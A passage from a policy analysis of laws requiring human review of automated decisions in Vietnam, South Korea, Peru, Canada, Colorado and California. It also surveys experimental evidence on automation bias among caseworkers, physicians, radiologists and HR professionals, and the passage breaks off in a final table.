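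An inspection might reach further. Article 28 requires the organisations concerned to supply training data and "other necessary information" to establish the cause of a violation or incident, subject to intellectual property law. Article 31 obliges officials to keep any source code and algorithms they receive confidential, so the legislators evidently expected some officials to receive them. It is unclear whether an inspector could insist on seeing the weights. The law doesn't expressly entitle inspectors to run their own test cases on a model either, although the authorities can order a reassessment after a serious incident. The authorities' strongest power over an uncooperative foreign company is probably to suspend its system in Vietnam, which would also hurt the Vietnamese agency relying on it.

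Lawyers disagree more about whom these powers apply to than about the powers themselves. *Need-to-know aspects ahead of AI law*, by Dang The Duc and Thai Gia Han of the law firm Indochine Counsel, suggests that the law can extend to the supply of a system developed entirely offshore. But Atsumi & Sakai's *Key Highlights of the Decree Implementing the Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says it is unclear whether the phrase "engaging in AI-related activities in Vietnam" covers a company that sells to Vietnamese customers directly from overseas, or a parent company abroad that operates a system inside its Vietnamese subsidiary. Tilleke & Gibbins likewise note that Decree 142 doesn't clarify the rule on local presence.

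VCI Legal wrote in May that it was still unclear which outside organisations were officially licensed to assess conformity, and advised providers to be particularly cautious about introducing high-risk systems. If none is licensed by the time the duties apply, a provider that needs certification will be unable to comply, however good its system is.

An earlier draft of the decree would have required every provider with a "foreign element" to have a local contact, regardless of risk. BSA (2026), a software trade association whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, objected to this requirement and to the six-day consultation period, which included a weekend. It argued that any such duty should fall on whoever was best placed to explain how a system is used, and that deployers should report incidents because they know the context. BSA's members benefit from this position, but the argument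 is still fair when applied to human review. It is much weaker for faults inside the model.

The AI Law provides for administrative sanctions, criminal prosecution and compensation, but leaves the government to specify the sanctions. Decree 142 contains no schedule of fines, according to *Decree 142/2026/NĐ-CP AI Law Compliance* by the compliance software vendor AesirX. Vietnam Briefing's *Vietnam Decree 401* (2026) reports that a separate decree, effective 22 December 2026, sets fines of up to 200 million dong (under US$8,000) for violations in the digital technology industry. However, the draft described in LuatVietnam's *Digital technology violators might face fines of up to VND 200 million* dealt with matters such as false claims for investment incentives and delayed technology parks, so the decree may not penalize missing human oversight.

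Compensation could be more expensive. When a high-risk system causes damage even though everyone complied with the rules, the deployer pays first and may then seek reimbursement from the provider or developer. Their contract can change that right, so a foreign developer with enough bargaining power could try to exclude it.

### South Korea and Peru

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, together with its enforcement decree. The Act applies to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or users in Korea. Article 34 requires companies that develop "high-impact" AI, or offer products and services built on it, to arrange for people to manage and supervise it. They must also keep documents showing what they did to make it safe and reliable. The decree requires companies to keep these documents for five years and to publish the name and contact details of the person in charge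 of supervision. It is easy to verify that a company has named a supervisor, but this is little evidence of how well people supervise a service that makes thousands of decisions a day.

The Act's definition of high-impact AI mentions loan screening, hiring and public services, but the science ministry's guidance gives weight to whether a person takes part in the final decision. At the launch, the ministry suggested that fully self-driving vehicles were about the only current example of high-impact AI. South Korea thus seems to share Vietnam's problem that a nominal reviewer may help a system avoid the rules on review. An organisation that only uses a finished AI product in its own work may also count as a "user", without the duties of an AI business.

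A foreign company with no office in South Korea must appoint a domestic agent if its annual revenue reaches 1 trillion won, its AI service revenue reaches 10 billion won, or it averages a million daily users in the country. A small foreign developer whose model screens every applicant at a few Korean banks could fall below all three thresholds. Officials investigating a suspected breach can demand material and enter business premises to examine records, but the Act gives them no express right to test a model. A company can be fined for poor supervision only if it ignores a ministry order to correct it, and the maximum fine is 30 million won, or about US$20,000.

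Peru's Supreme Decree 115-2025-PCM, published in September 2025, implements a 2023 law promoting AI. The uses it classes as high-risk include hiring, credit assessment and access to social programmes, so the benefits model would probably qualify. Organisations using such systems must have them supervised by people who can intervene, and must document how the systems work. These duties phase in over several years, depending on the sector. The decree doesn't appear to require foreign developers to appoint a local representative, and it sets no fines of its own. Enforcement therefore depends largely on bodies such as the data protection authority, acting under their existing laws.

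### Canada's right to test

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making binds federal departments and applies to developers only through their contracts with those departments. It covers technology that assists an official's judgment as well as technology that replaces it, so a department can't avoid the directive by adding a caseworker.

Before using a system, the department completes a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publishes the result. The score places the system at one of four levels according to how serious and lasting its effects could be, from brief and reversible at Level I to irreversible at Level IV. At Levels I and II, the system may decide without direct human involvement. At Levels III and IV, the process must include specific points for human intervention, and a person must make the final decision. A Level III system also needs approval from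 the department's most senior official, and a Level IV system needs approval from the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees government administration.

Whether a system needs human reviewers therefore depends on its score. If the benefits agency were Canadian and rated a refused claim as a short-term loss that an appeal could reverse, its system might be placed at Level II and need no reviewers. A claimant evicted while waiting for the appeal would disagree with that rating. But the assessment is public, so outsiders can challenge the answers, and an inspector can compare them with what happened to claimants.

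The directive is also unusually explicit about proprietary software. A department using such software must ensure that the government "retains the right to access and test" the system, including its proprietary components, when an audit, investigation or court case requires it. The government can authorise outside experts to do this, subject to safeguards against disclosure. An inspector could therefore run test claims through a foreign developer's model without waiting for a statute or a foreign regulator's help.

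This right depends on the contract, though. If the department buys from a Canadian company that rents its model from a foreign developer, the developer has promised the department nothing unless the Canadian company obtained the same terms from the developer. Permission to test a hosted model also doesn't guarantee access to its weights. But a buyer has the most power over a developer before signing, and the directive instructs departments to use it then.

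As of early December 2026, no penalty for absent or empty human review is publicly known under any of the four instruments. It is too early to conclude much from this. Vietnam's deadlines for systems already in use are 1 September 2027 in health, education and finance, and 1 March 2027 in other sectors. South Korea's science ministry promised not to impose fines for at least a year after the Act took effect. The Peruvian and Canadian instruments do not provide for fines.

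| Country | Who must act | What the human must do | Evidence to keep | Reaching the developer or testing the model | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | Providers and deployers of listed systems; public decision-makers more generally | Oversee the system and be able to intervene; officials must review its results | Classification dossier, conformity results, technical files and logs; impact assessments by public agencies | Local contact for foreign high-risk providers, and a presence or representative for a few; no express right to test | Sanctions and compensation in principle; no clear fine for oversight failures |
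| South Korea | Companies that develop high-impact AI or offer services built on it | Manage and supervise the system | Documents on safety measures, for five years | Domestic agent for large foreign companies; officials can examine records; no express right to test | Up to 30 million won for ignoring a corrective order |
| Peru | Organisations that develop or use high-risk AI | Supervise the system and be able to intervene | Documentation of how the system works | No apparent duty to appoint a local representative | None of its own |
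| Canada | Federal departments | Nothing directly at Levels I and II; intervene and make the final decision at Levels III and IV | Published impact assessment and records of decisions | Right to access and test proprietary software, through the contract | Internal government measures; no fines |

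## How do Colorado and California make a firm prove that a person decided?

If a Colorado recruiter sees an applicant's AI score before rejecting them, the state presumes that the score mattered, and the employer may have to prove that it didn't materially influence the rejection. This rule applies to decisions from 1 January 2027. By contrast, the European rules on solely automated decisions let a firm judge its own human review and mostly leave others to challenge it.

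The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* replaced a 2024 AI law that never took effect. Byte Back (2026), a legal blog, describes the new Act as narrower and centred on transparency and disclosure. The Act covers decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care, essential government services and public benefits. It excludes fraud prevention and most decisions by organisations under the federal health privacy law, and it treats insurers that already follow Colorado's rules on algorithms as compliant.

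It is unclear whether Colorado's Act would cover the benefits agency. Public benefits are on the list, but the Act defines a deployer as "a person doing business in Colorado", which fits a private contractor that processes claims better than a government department.

### When an AI score counts as an influence

The Act applies to a tool only if its output "materially influences" a decision, meaning that it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for example by ranking people, scoring them or narrowing the options. An outsider can rarely prove this effect, because it depends on what the recruiter would have done without the score. The Act lets the Attorney General, who enforces it, address this by writing presumptions, which are conclusions that hold unless the firm disproves them.

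Colorado Attorney General Phil Weiser adopted the rules on 19 November 2026, but they were not yet final in early December. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) quotes the adopted text, under which the presumption arises if the tool produced a rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person and the deployer reviewed it "before or during the decision-making process". Nobody has to show that the deployer relied on the output.

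In a hiring example in the rules, a manager reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and looks at each candidate's AI score. The presumption applies because the manager saw the scores, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of the manager's review. In a variant, the manager picks whoever the tool ranked first and checks no other information, so the employer has nothing to rebut the presumption with.

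The case is simpler when the software filters out an applicant before anyone sees the application. The employer cannot name a person who reviewed it, and the Act expressly lists constraining a decision as a way of affecting its outcome.

To rebut the presumption, an employer can show that the manager independently analysed substantial information other than the AI output. It can also show that the manager had "the time reasonably necessary" for this, the authority to conduct their own review and expertise in the subject. An inspector could check most of this without the developer's help, using interview notes, calendars, job descriptions and records of when the manager opened each file.

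Colorado's reference to time is unusual, and Article 26 of the EU AI Act has no equivalent. A deployer in Colorado that gave a reviewer 90 seconds for a disputed disability claim would struggle to rebut the presumption.

It is still hard to prove that a manager judged a candidate independently of the score. A manager who sees a score of 91 and then warms to the candidate in the interview may write the same notes as one who would have liked the candidate anyway. An employer could hide the score until the manager had recorded a rating, and the log would show which came first. If the manager's decision was final before the score appeared, the presumption arguably wouldn't arise, but the purpose of buying the score would then be unclear.

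The employer can also point to a decision that went against the tool's output. This is good evidence in a single case, since a manager who rejected the top-ranked candidate evidently wasn't just following the ranking. But an employer could stage a few disagreements to create such evidence.

A firm may be able to rebut the presumption without a human decision. AFSA (2026), a trade association for lenders, objected that the August draft built its rebuttal evidence around a human decision-maker, although many credit decisions are largely automated. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written for the US Chamber of Commerce, reports that the October draft accepted consistently applied cut-offs as grounds for rebuttal. Under that draft, a lender that refused everyone below a fixed income could cite the cut-off instead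 of a loan officer's decision. The presumption therefore concerns whether the AI output mattered, and a person's independent judgment is only one way to show that it didn't.

The Act's duties to notify the applicant, explain the decision and offer human review apply only if the output materially influenced the decision. As under the GDPR, the employer is the first to judge whether it did, so rejected applicants may never learn that they had a score. The burden of proof matters only if the Attorney General investigates. For the 2026–27 financial year, the legislature gave the Department of Law $46,190 to implement the Act, assuming it would need 0.4 of a full-time employee.

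### The right to a second look

Under the Act, a person can ask for "meaningful human review and reconsideration" of a decision that went against them if a covered tool materially influenced it. This is complaint review, separate from whatever the recruiter did the first time.

The deployer chooses the reviewer, who must be trained to conduct the review and have authority to approve, change or override the decision. The reviewer must consider the available relevant primary evidence and must not "default to the system output". They also need enough information to understand the output's intended use, its main limitations, the kinds of data behind it and the principal factors that produced it.

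This definition covers more of the five claims than the repealed New York law did, because it includes the evidence and the reviewer's independence as well as training and authority. It doesn't mention time. The Act itself also doesn't require a new reviewer, so a firm might try to appoint the manager who made the original decision.

Under the adopted rules, as Staney quotes them, AI also "may not assist" in this review. This bars a firm from having a second model check the first and draft a letter for someone to sign. An inspector could find such a model in the firm's own software but would struggle to detect a reviewer who pasted the file into a chatbot on their phone.

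The firm must confirm a request for review within 10 days and complete the review within 45. Suppose an employer rejects an applicant on 4 January 2027. It has 30 days to send a notice explaining the tool's role, so the notice might arrive on 3 February. If the applicant requests a review on 10 February and both periods run from that date, the employer has until 20 February to confirm the request and until 27 March to finish the review. By then, the employer may well have hired someone else. A late review is more useful to someone refused a loan, because the lender can still grant the loan.

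Firms must offer this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". NetChoice, a trade association for online businesses, wanted the rules to confirm that what is reasonable depends on factors such as the number of decisions, the size of the organisation, the cost and the availability of qualified reviewers. Some allowance makes sense, because a landlord with two flats can't employ an appeals team. But if making many decisions excuses a firm from reviewing them, the firms that automate most will have the weakest duty to review. A better test might compare the cost of a review with the harm the decision causes, which would make it hard for a firm to refuse a review to someone who had lost their home.

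### Can a deployer explain a tool it doesn't understand?

Most deployers buy or rent their tools, so the Act requires developers to give them documentation that describes the tool's intended uses, its known harmful uses and limitations, and, as far as the developer knows them, the categories of training data. The documentation must also include instructions for using and monitoring the tool and, where applicable, for meaningful human review.

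Developers must notify deployers of updates likely to materially affect the tool's outputs or performance, and keep records such as version identifiers and changelogs for at least three years. These records could help an inspector work out which version of a model scored an applicant, even if the developer has since replaced it.

A firm that builds on another company's model can have these duties too. Suppose a Denver software company turns a rented general-purpose model into a tool for ranking CVs and sells it for hiring decisions. The company is then a developer under the Act, so it must document the tool's limitations even though it may know little about the underlying model. The model's maker is not responsible as a developer if the Denver company's modifications changed the model's intended use, or if the maker didn't know that its model was part of the tool. According to Byte Back,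 the August draft of the rules called firms in the middle of the chain "midstream developers" and extended duties to them.

Developers can protect trade secrets, but must tell the deployer if they withhold information it needs for its notices to consumers. The deployer can usually still meet its own duty to explain. It must always describe the decision and the tool's role in plain language, but must give details such as the tool's version and the sources of the personal data only to the extent that the developer supplied the necessary information. If the deployer itself withholds a trade secret, it must tell the consumer. An employer might therefore satisfy the Act by telling an applicant that a tool ranked them 41st out of 60 and that the vendor won't disclose more, even if that doesn't help the applicant understand what went wrong.

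Withheld information is a bigger problem for human review, because the reviewer must have enough information to understand the principal factors behind the output. The developer's duty to supply necessary information refers to the section on notices, not the one on human review. For review, the developer must provide instructions "where applicable", but these might not include the principal factors.

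The definition of human review also says that disclosure of source code, model weights or other trade secrets is not required. This could mean that the developer can keep its code secret but the reviewer must still have a usable account of the factors. It could also mean that the review still counts as meaningful when the developer calls the factors themselves a trade secret. The first reading seems better, because the second would let a developer's confidentiality policy remove one of the conditions for meaningful review.

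An inspector who can't see the model can still check whether the reviewer had a document listing the principal factors. But a vendor's sheet could list "skills and experience" when the model's output depended largely on gaps in employment, and the reviewer could follow that sheet in good faith. The Act doesn't expressly let the Attorney General test a model, although Colorado's consumer protection law may give the office other powers to demand evidence.

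The October draft of the rules was stricter about what deployers should know. Crenshaw objected that it made them name the sources of personal data and assumed they knew where their vendors' information came from. The draft also let people obtain their own final score or ranking as personal data. Crenshaw warned that people could use scores to work out how a confidential model operates. That is a real concern for fraud models, but an applicant's own score is also some of the most useful evidence they could have, because it shows whether the decision followed the tool's recommendation.

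Deployers must keep the records reasonably necessary to demonstrate compliance for at least three years after a decision, compared with the EU AI Act's six-month minimum for system logs. The examples given for these compliance records are about the tool, such as its version and changes to it. In Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment filed in October, Kerry Thornhill asked for records of what human reviewers considered, which an inspector would need more than another record of changes to the tool.

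### California's two approaches

California's regulations on automated decisions also take effect on 1 January 2027. They implement the state's consumer privacy law, so they apply only to businesses above certain thresholds, such as about $28 million in annual revenue. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that the regulations cover tools that "substantially replace" human decision-making, meaning the business uses them to make a significant decision without human involvement.

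Human involvement requires the reviewer to know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

California would probably treat both managers in Colorado's hiring example much as Colorado does. The manager who interviewed everyone would take the tool outside California's regulations, provided that they understood the scores and could depart from them, while the tool would stay covered if the manager hired the top-ranked candidate without looking further. The states differ in who has to prove what happened. Zweifel-Keegan describes no Californian equivalent of Colorado's presumption, so California's regulator would probably have to show that human involvement was missing, using evidence that the business holds.

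| What the firm claims | Colorado: rebutting the presumption | Colorado: review after a refusal | California: human involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person acted | Evidence of the person's own review | Review by a designated person | Analysis of the output and other relevant information |
| They had authority | Authority to conduct their own review | Authority to approve, change or override | Authority to make or change the decision |
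| They had time and information | Reasonably necessary time; substantial information beyond the output | Primary evidence and an understanding of the output; no stated minimum time | Knowledge of how to interpret the output; no stated minimum time |
| They judged independently | Independent analysis; a decision against the output also helps | No defaulting to the output | A decision based on their analysis |
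| An override would have worked | Not a separate requirement | Reconsideration of the decision | Not a separate requirement |

California requires a business to give more detail before it uses a tool. The business must tell people how it uses the output, what the human's role is, and how it will make the decision if they opt out. An inspector can compare that description with what employees do. The business must also offer either an opt-out or an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. Exceptions include hiring tools that only assess someone's ability to do the job and that work without unlawful discrimination, so some rejected applicants will have no right to a human appeal under these regulations. The regulations also don't cover insurance or public benefits.

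California's SB 947, signed on 30 September 2026 and effective from 1 July 2027, requires a person to corroborate some decisions to discipline or dismiss workers. In ordinary usage, corroborating a claim means finding support for it elsewhere. For example, if warehouse software reports that a packer was idle for two hours, a manager would not corroborate the report by rereading it. The manager would have to check another source, such as the maintenance log, which might show that the conveyor had broken down.

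Corroboration is also easier to inspect than approval. If the manager keeps a record, an inspector can look for the other evidence and judge whether it supports the dismissal, without knowing how the software measured idleness. Italy's draft decrees are weaker in this respect because they would let a manager "validate" a decision without requiring the manager to find anything new.

### What businesses and privacy groups object to

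The presumption in the October draft applied when the decision-maker had reviewed the output and the decision was consistent with it, so a trained reviewer who independently agreed with an accurate tool would trigger it. Crenshaw argued that this confused correlation with causation, penalised accuracy and removed the incentive to conduct human review at all.

The first criticism has some merit. In the adopted wording that Staney quotes, the presumption doesn't depend on the person agreeing with the tool, but disagreement still helps to rebut it. A recruiter who agrees with a good tool therefore needs better records than one who overrides it. The argument about incentives is weaker, because a firm that wants to rebut the presumption by showing that a person decided needs a real review and a record of it. Without the presumption, the firm could save money by skipping the review and the record.

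The statute requires a trained reviewer who has authority to override the decision, considers primary evidence, understands the output and does not default to it. Crenshaw also said that the rules on human review went further than the statute, but described the statute as requiring only the training and the authority. Rules that spell out how to show that a firm meets the other requirements are not obviously excessive, although the details could still burden small firms.

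Timing is a stronger objection. The Attorney General adopted the rules six weeks before the Act takes effect, and firms need time to change their software and train reviewers. The Chamber wanted at least twelve months after the final rules were published, a grace period or staged deadlines. Instead, the Attorney General's office said it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw pointed out that this promise doesn't bind future enforcement decisions.

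The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay filed joint comments in October. They called the draft a positive step but warned that deployers could use some of its provisions to evade responsibility. In July, the three groups had asked for a broader definition of the decisions covered and for risk assessments before deployment, according to EPIC.

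The worry about evasion seems justified, because firms decide for themselves whether they can rebut the presumption. One improvement would be to make a firm record why it treats a tool as outside the Act, so that an investigator could compare those reasons with what the firm knew at the time.

### The pause in enforcement

Only the Attorney General can enforce the Act, which creates no new right for individuals to sue. Until 2030, the Attorney General must generally give a firm 60 days to fix a violation that the office considers fixable, unless the violation was knowing or repeated.

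A lawsuit may delay enforcement further. The AI company xAI sued to block the 2024 law on constitutional grounds, and on 27 April 2026 a federal magistrate judge paused enforcement at the request of xAI, the US Justice Department and Colorado's Attorney General. The pause lasts until 14 days after the court rules on a preliminary injunction, a temporary order blocking a law while a case continues. HR Dive (2026) reports that xAI was to request the injunction, or amend its complaint, within 28 days of Colorado adopting either rules for the 2024 law or new legislation.

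The governor signed the replacement Act on 14 May. xAI's deadline was 11 June if counted from that date, or would be 17 December if counted from the adoption of the rules in November. No ruling on an injunction is publicly known as of early December 2026. Lawyers writing for National Law Review thought that the new Act made many of xAI's claims moot. The company had challenged a ban on algorithmic discrimination, whereas the new Act mainly requires notices, records and review.

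Staney wrote on 3 December that the pause still applied. A court might have to decide whether an order about the 2024 law extends to the Act that replaced it. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that the order shields firms from penalties and investigation for violations during the pause, even after the pause ends. If the order covers the new Act, a firm that refuses someone a human review in January 2027 may never face a penalty for it, even if xAI loses.

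## When do human reviewers catch the machine's mistakes?

Colorado lets an employer rebut its presumption by showing that the manager had time, authority, expertise and information besides the AI output. Experiments suggest that all four matter, but that reviewers who have most of them can still approve wrong outputs.

### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias can lead people to follow a system's bad advice and to overlook problems the system doesn't flag. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that researchers saw both errors in aviation and monitoring work long before current AI. At the benefits agency, a caseworker might refuse a valid claim because the model recommended refusal, or miss a forged payslip because the model didn't flag it.

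The opposite failing is unwarranted distrust, often called algorithm aversion. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) measured both failings among the American public and at the US Military Academy at West Point. Participants made an identification, saw an AI recommendation and could then change their answer. When the recommendation contradicted their first answer, the public switched to a wrong answer in 9.0 per cent of cases and the West Point group in 3.9 per cent. Both groups rejected correct advice far more often, in about 45 per cent of cases, though some of these rejections may reflect attachment to the first answer rather than distrust of machines.

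A reviewer has to avoid both failings to do any good. Suppose the agency's model is right on 95 per cent of its 1,200 daily claims and wrong on the other 60. If the caseworkers catch half of the errors, they fix 30. If they also overturn 3 per cent of the 1,140 correct recommendations, they add 34 new errors, and the agency makes 64 wrong decisions that day instead of 60. The review might still be worthwhile if the caseworkers mostly correct wrongful refusals and the new errors are small overpayments.

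### What happens when the advice is wrong

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the agency's situation. It tested 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits, who help people apply for food stamps and other programmes. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about California's rules. A control group of 31 worked alone, while the other 94 saw a simulated chatbot's suggestion beside every question. The researchers set the chatbot's accuracy at one of ten levels between 53 and 100 per cent.

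Caseworkers working alone got 49 per cent of questions right, and those with the most accurate chatbots got 76 per cent. On the 35 questions that had appeared with a wrong suggestion for at least some participants, the control group got 38 per cent right, and a wrong suggestion lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points. Wrong suggestions did the most damage on easy questions, where they cut accuracy by about two-thirds. Many caseworkers therefore got questions wrong that they would probably have got right alone.

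Caseworkers also couldn't tell a good chatbot from a bad one. The correlation between a chatbot's perceived and actual accuracy was 0.04, or almost none. Caseworkers reported following roughly 70 per cent of suggestions, and Gosciak and colleagues found no significant difference in agreement between good and bad chatbots. As a result, caseworkers followed too much bad advice and too little good advice, and even those whose chatbot was always right scored only 65 per cent on the hard questions.

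The answers did not affect any client's food benefits, and the caseworkers normally advise applicants rather than decide claims. More than a third of the caseworkers failed an attention check. The researchers kept them in the main results because distraction is part of the job, and found a similar pattern without them.

Doctors do better on average, but bad advice misleads them too. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan, 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. That group scored 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning against 84.9 per cent for the others, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. The loss was presumably larger on the cases with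 flawed recommendations, since the other three recommendations were sound. Because the researchers wrote the errors themselves, it matters little that ChatGPT-4o is now an old model.

The steepest drops in reviewers' accuracy come from mammography. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced readers.

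Another mammography study suggests how this happens. When the AI wrongly gave the all-clear, readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, dropped from 71 to 39 per cent, according to *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* on the radiology news site AuntMinnie. Eye-tracking showed that they also spent less time looking at the cancers. They seem to have partly stopped searching, rather than weighing the evidence and siding with the machine.

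Reviewers may do better in real work than in experiments. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a stranger would reoffend. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did tasks close to their own jobs. The survey's explanation is that many participants had no incentive to check.

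The trials with caseworkers and physicians weaken that reassurance, because those participants worked on material from their own fields. But they had no real client or patient either, so the effect of incentives is still unknown. The experiments also used far more errors than a good model would make. A reviewer who meets one error in a hundred cases has less reason to stay alert than one who meets three in six, so reviewers could well do worse in an office than in the experiments.

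### Professionals with a discriminatory adviser

Unlike a wrong diagnosis, discrimination may show up only across many cases. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human overseers prevent it. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or loan. The professionals' pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had done at adding numbers, or how much money the applicant had paid back.

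About a third of the participants decided alone. Another third got advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest got advice from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers warned the last group that relying on the generic AI could lead them to discriminate, and the screen showed how each characteristic affected an applicant's grade.

The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic, discriminatory one, and they followed neither closely. When one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the advice. Yet the generic AI changed the outcome. Professionals deciding alone somewhat favoured women, those with the fair AI showed no such preference, and those with the generic AI discriminated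 against women and Italians.

Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias, which is fair for individual choices. But a weak influence in the same direction over thousands of choices is enough to change who gets hired. A reviewer who sees one pair of applicants at a time is unlikely to notice it, so someone also has to examine the totals. Gaube and colleagues call this systemic oversight and distinguish it from real-time checks on single outputs.

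Researchers who plant an error know the right answer, but in hiring, people may not agree on one. *Automation bias in the AI Act* points out that an overseer and a developer may disagree about which outcome is fair, which makes it hard to say that bias caused the overseer to make a mistake. It concludes that expert testimony is, for now, the only viable way to prove that automation bias occurred.

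### What the older evidence got right

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 documents: 23 laws and bills, eight pieces of official guidance and ten documents about two controversial types of American risk assessment. It found that policymakers rarely cited evidence that human oversight protects anyone, and that the vast majority of research suggested people couldn't reliably perform the oversight the policies required.

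Green's second criticism was that these policies can do harm. An agency may adopt a faulty algorithm because a human will supposedly catch its errors, and then blame the human for missing them. Green therefore wanted agencies to justify both the algorithm and the oversight publicly before using them. Green found the 41 documents by looking for recent laws and well-known controversies, so they weren't a random sample, but neither criticism depends on exact proportions.

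*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 100 experiments. On average, people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. The combination did better than either alone where people outperformed the AI, and worse than the AI alone where the AI outperformed people. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a follow-up in which AI agents find and code new studies as they appear, puts the average shortfall at 0.35 standard deviations. The margins of error overlap, so it isn't clear that the shortfall has grown.

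These averages support Green, but they measure synergy, in which the human and the AI together outperform either alone. Gaube and colleagues distinguish synergy from error detection, which is what human-in-the-loop mandates generally require. A reviewer can catch some serious errors without reaching synergy. Still, the pattern that Vaccaro and colleagues found suggests that the mandates will work less well as models overtake people at more tasks, because reviewers will have fewer errors to find and more correct outputs that they could wrongly change.

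### Social workers who made good use of a score

The best evidence that human review can work comes from child protection. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a 17-month trial covering 4,681 children in a Colorado county, where teams of about five social workers meet each weekday morning to decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For about half of the households, chosen at random, the team could see a score from 1 to 20 that predicted how likely a child was to enter foster care within two years.

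Children whose teams could see the score went on to have 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams didn't investigate more families overall. A broader index of harm, built from hospital records, fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which was only just statistically significant (p = 0.046).

The teams considered more than the score when choosing which families to investigate. The score summarised a family's history with the authorities but left out the new allegation, which the team had just heard read aloud. Notes from the meetings suggest that having the history in one number left workers freer to discuss what had changed in the family.

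The trial compared teams with and without the score, so it shows directly that the algorithm helped the people. Because letting the algorithm decide alone was legally and practically impossible, Grimon and Mills estimated how it would have done and concluded that the teams probably did better. This estimate is weaker evidence than the trial, but it fits a finding from radiology. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found that extra information about the patient improved radiologists' performance, while AI predictions on average did not.

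The benefits agency may lack this advantage. If its model has already read everything in the claim file, a caseworker who reads the same file may have nothing to add. A caseworker who can phone the claimant and ask about a strange deposit could add new information, but 90 seconds is too short for that call.

### What a reviewer needs

The European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) adopts four necessary conditions for effective human oversight from Sterz and colleagues (2024). Overseers need a means of intervening, the relevant information, the agency to override the system, and "fitting intentions", which roughly means they are trying to protect the people affected. The experiments suggest a longer list: authority, knowledge of the system's limits, evidence beyond the output, time, competence, independence and a motive to disagree.

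Reviewers can lose the power to override a system in practice even when the rules still grant it. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers could override it, but the EDPS recounts that some local managers discouraged or prohibited this for fear of scrutiny from above. Small obstacles can also deter reviewers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment with 2,784 people in which participants corrected fewer AI errors when a correction took extra effort.

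Reviewers need to know the system's limits in enough detail to use that knowledge. The Colorado social workers knew what information the score used and had practised on examples in which it would mislead them, such as a clear allegation of sexual abuse against a family with no history. The Los Angeles caseworkers had nothing comparable. The benefits agency could do the equivalent by giving its reviewers a note that the model often misreads irregular earnings, with three or four real claims that it got wrong.

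Reviewers also need evidence they can check the output against. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of medical education, reports that people defer to a system more as its output becomes harder to verify. A caseworker can check a model's claim that someone has £9,000 in savings against a bank statement, but if the model outputs only a fraud risk of 0.82, the caseworker has no document to compare it with.

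Competence helps, but job titles and years of service are poor measures of it. When the machine's suggestion was wrong, the most experienced mammogram readers did much better than the novices but still misread more than half of the cases. Experience made little difference among the Los Angeles caseworkers, perhaps because they covered so many programmes that few knew these rules well.

A reviewer who has all this may still have no incentive to disagree with the machine. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, matched tax records with welfare claims and sent out debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but the EDPS says that many processed them without proper review because their targets rewarded volume. Private employers can also influence reviewers' decisions. When the Joint Research Centre interviewed 13 of the participants in its study,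 they said they put their company's interests before their own view of fairness.

### Eighty-four seconds

Half an hour a day for meetings and email leaves each of the four caseworkers seven hours, or 100,800 seconds in total. Divided by 1,200 claims, that is 84 seconds per claim instead of 90. If the caseworkers each take two 15-minute breaks, it falls to 78.

A claim might contain an application form, a payslip, a bank statement and a tenancy agreement. If opening each document and finding the right page takes 15 seconds, the caseworker has 24 seconds left to read all four, compare them with the recommendation and record a decision.

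This seems short compared with other people's working times. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases, with or without a language model.

| Task | Time per case | Material |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing a claim at the benefits agency | 84 seconds available | A whole claim file |
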